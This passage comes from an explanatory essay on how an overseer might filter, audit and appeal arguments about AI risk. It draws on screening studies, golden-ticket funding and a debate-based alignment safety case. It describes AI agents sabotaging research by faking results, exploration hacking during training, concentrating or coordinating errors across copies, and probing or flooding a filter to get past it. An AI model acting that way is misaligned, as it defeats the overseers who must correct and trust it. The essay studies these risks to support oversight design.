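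Planted arguments can also test human readers, though the evidence that they improve readers' performance is weaker than the case for using them to measure it. Airport security systems project images of weapons into travellers' bags, immediately tell screeners that the image was a test, and send those who do badly for more training. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 people searched for a rare letter among similar shapes. Adding test searches with a known target helped them find more of the real targets, with no clear rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, people improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the test searches. Planting only mathematical arguments might therefore do little for readers' attention to experimental ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did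 not detect more cancers than having two people screen each image.

### One appeal, with new evidence

Appeals can correct some false rejections, but each appeal or new draft gives an unsound argument another chance to pass. If an unsound argument has a 5% chance of passing each review, a limit of one appeal keeps its total chance to about 10%.

The requirement for new evidence has some indirect support. Since 2017, a Danish foundation has used "golden tickets", which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang imitated this by picking rejected papers whose highest score was well above their second highest. These papers did no better than a random draw, and their average citation rank was 7.75 percentile points below that of papers with the best average scores. One reader's enthusiasm therefore seems a poor reason to reopen a case. However, a reviewer using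 a real golden ticket may know things that a score doesn't show, and average results reveal little about the rare exceptional paper that golden tickets are meant to rescue.

New evidence could be a further test result, a formal proof of a disputed step, or a demonstration that the filter misread something. Better wording would not count. A different reader should review the appeal without seeing the first verdict.

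### Where peer review misleads

Much of the evidence behind this procedure comes from journals, where a rejected author can try another journal. Jiang's simulation of business journals in *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) assumes that authors send a desk-rejected paper straight to another journal of the same standing, and move down only after three such rejections. When only one overseer can review an argument, the audit and the appeal have to provide the second chance that other journals give a rejected paper.

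Human authors also get tired and have reputations to protect, which limits how much weak work they send, and they rarely act together. Copies of an AI system could together send a thousand plausible objections about minor points and use up the reviewers' time while an important claim went unexamined. Ranking disputes by value per hour of review gives some protection, provided the copies can't also inflate the estimates of the stakes.

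The largest difference from journal review is how quickly senders can adapt. Authors learn what a journal accepts over years, from a few decisions on their own papers. A developer can train an AI system on thousands of a filter's decisions in one run, and may unintentionally teach it to get past the filter. The overseer therefore has to repeat the planted tests after every change to the senders' models.

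Keeping the criteria secret makes senders slower to adapt to them, but each decision reveals something about them. If a filter rejects everything below a certain whole-number score from 0 to 100, a sender who can estimate the scores can find the cut-off with about seven well-chosen submissions, because each result halves the range of possible cut-offs. A cap of two submissions a month would stretch this to four months for one sender, but a group that pools its results could do it faster. Secrecy also leaves honest senders guessing what to supply and prevents outsiders from pointing out foolish criteria.

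Publishing criteria works well when they are hard to fake. If senders know that a valid formal proof will be read sooner, they have a reason to write proofs. The editor in Achim's model similarly commits to a rule in advance to influence what authors choose to write. Publishing a preference for cautious wording, however, would change the wording without improving the arguments. A sensible division is to publish what a good argument should contain and keep secret which arguments are plants, which ones the audit will draw, and exactly how the AI judges score.

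### What the overseer would have to establish

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. They would have to defend four claims:

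1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays the game well is honest, apart from a small share of mistakes.
3. The share of mistakes stays small during use, because training through debate continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the agent avoids certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The second claim depends on avoiding obfuscated arguments and on the judges having no systematic biases. Their random mistakes matter less because they should average out over training.

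The fourth claim rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose a run involves 2,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, and effective sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. The agent would make two errors on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 20,000. But an agent attempting sabotage could concentrate its errors in one run, or copies of it could spread the sabotage over many runs. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to keep runs separate, and acknowledge that copies might coordinate without communicating because they share an underlying system.

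The developers also check each finished paper with several debates and use the paper only if it wins them all. If a debate passes a false paper 20% of the time and a true one 90% of the time, and the debates err independently, three debates would pass 0.8% of false papers and 73% of true ones. The developers would reject more true papers than with a single debate, in return for passing fewer false ones. If the same models debate and judge each time, they would repeat some of their mistakes, so more than 0.8% of false papers would pass.

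Triage weakens the third claim most. In the sketch, every answer and action is debated, so the agent is always under pressure to be honest. An overseer who sends only the most valuable disputes to debate removes that pressure from everything else, and an agent could learn which kinds of error never reach a judge. Debating a random sample of ordinary outputs as well would restore some of the pressure, but nobody has worked out how large the sample would have to be.

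Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". The argument also covers only settings where a few errors do little damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI tend to justify a system once it is built, while older safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, an overseer should include rejected warnings in the safety case and review them again as the system and its uses change.

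An overseer who uses triage would need to defend a fifth claim, that the rejected pile contains no sound argument that the system is dangerous. The audit of 300 can't establish this, because even if it found no sound arguments, up to 94 could remain among the rejected, and one of them might be a warning that should have stopped the release.
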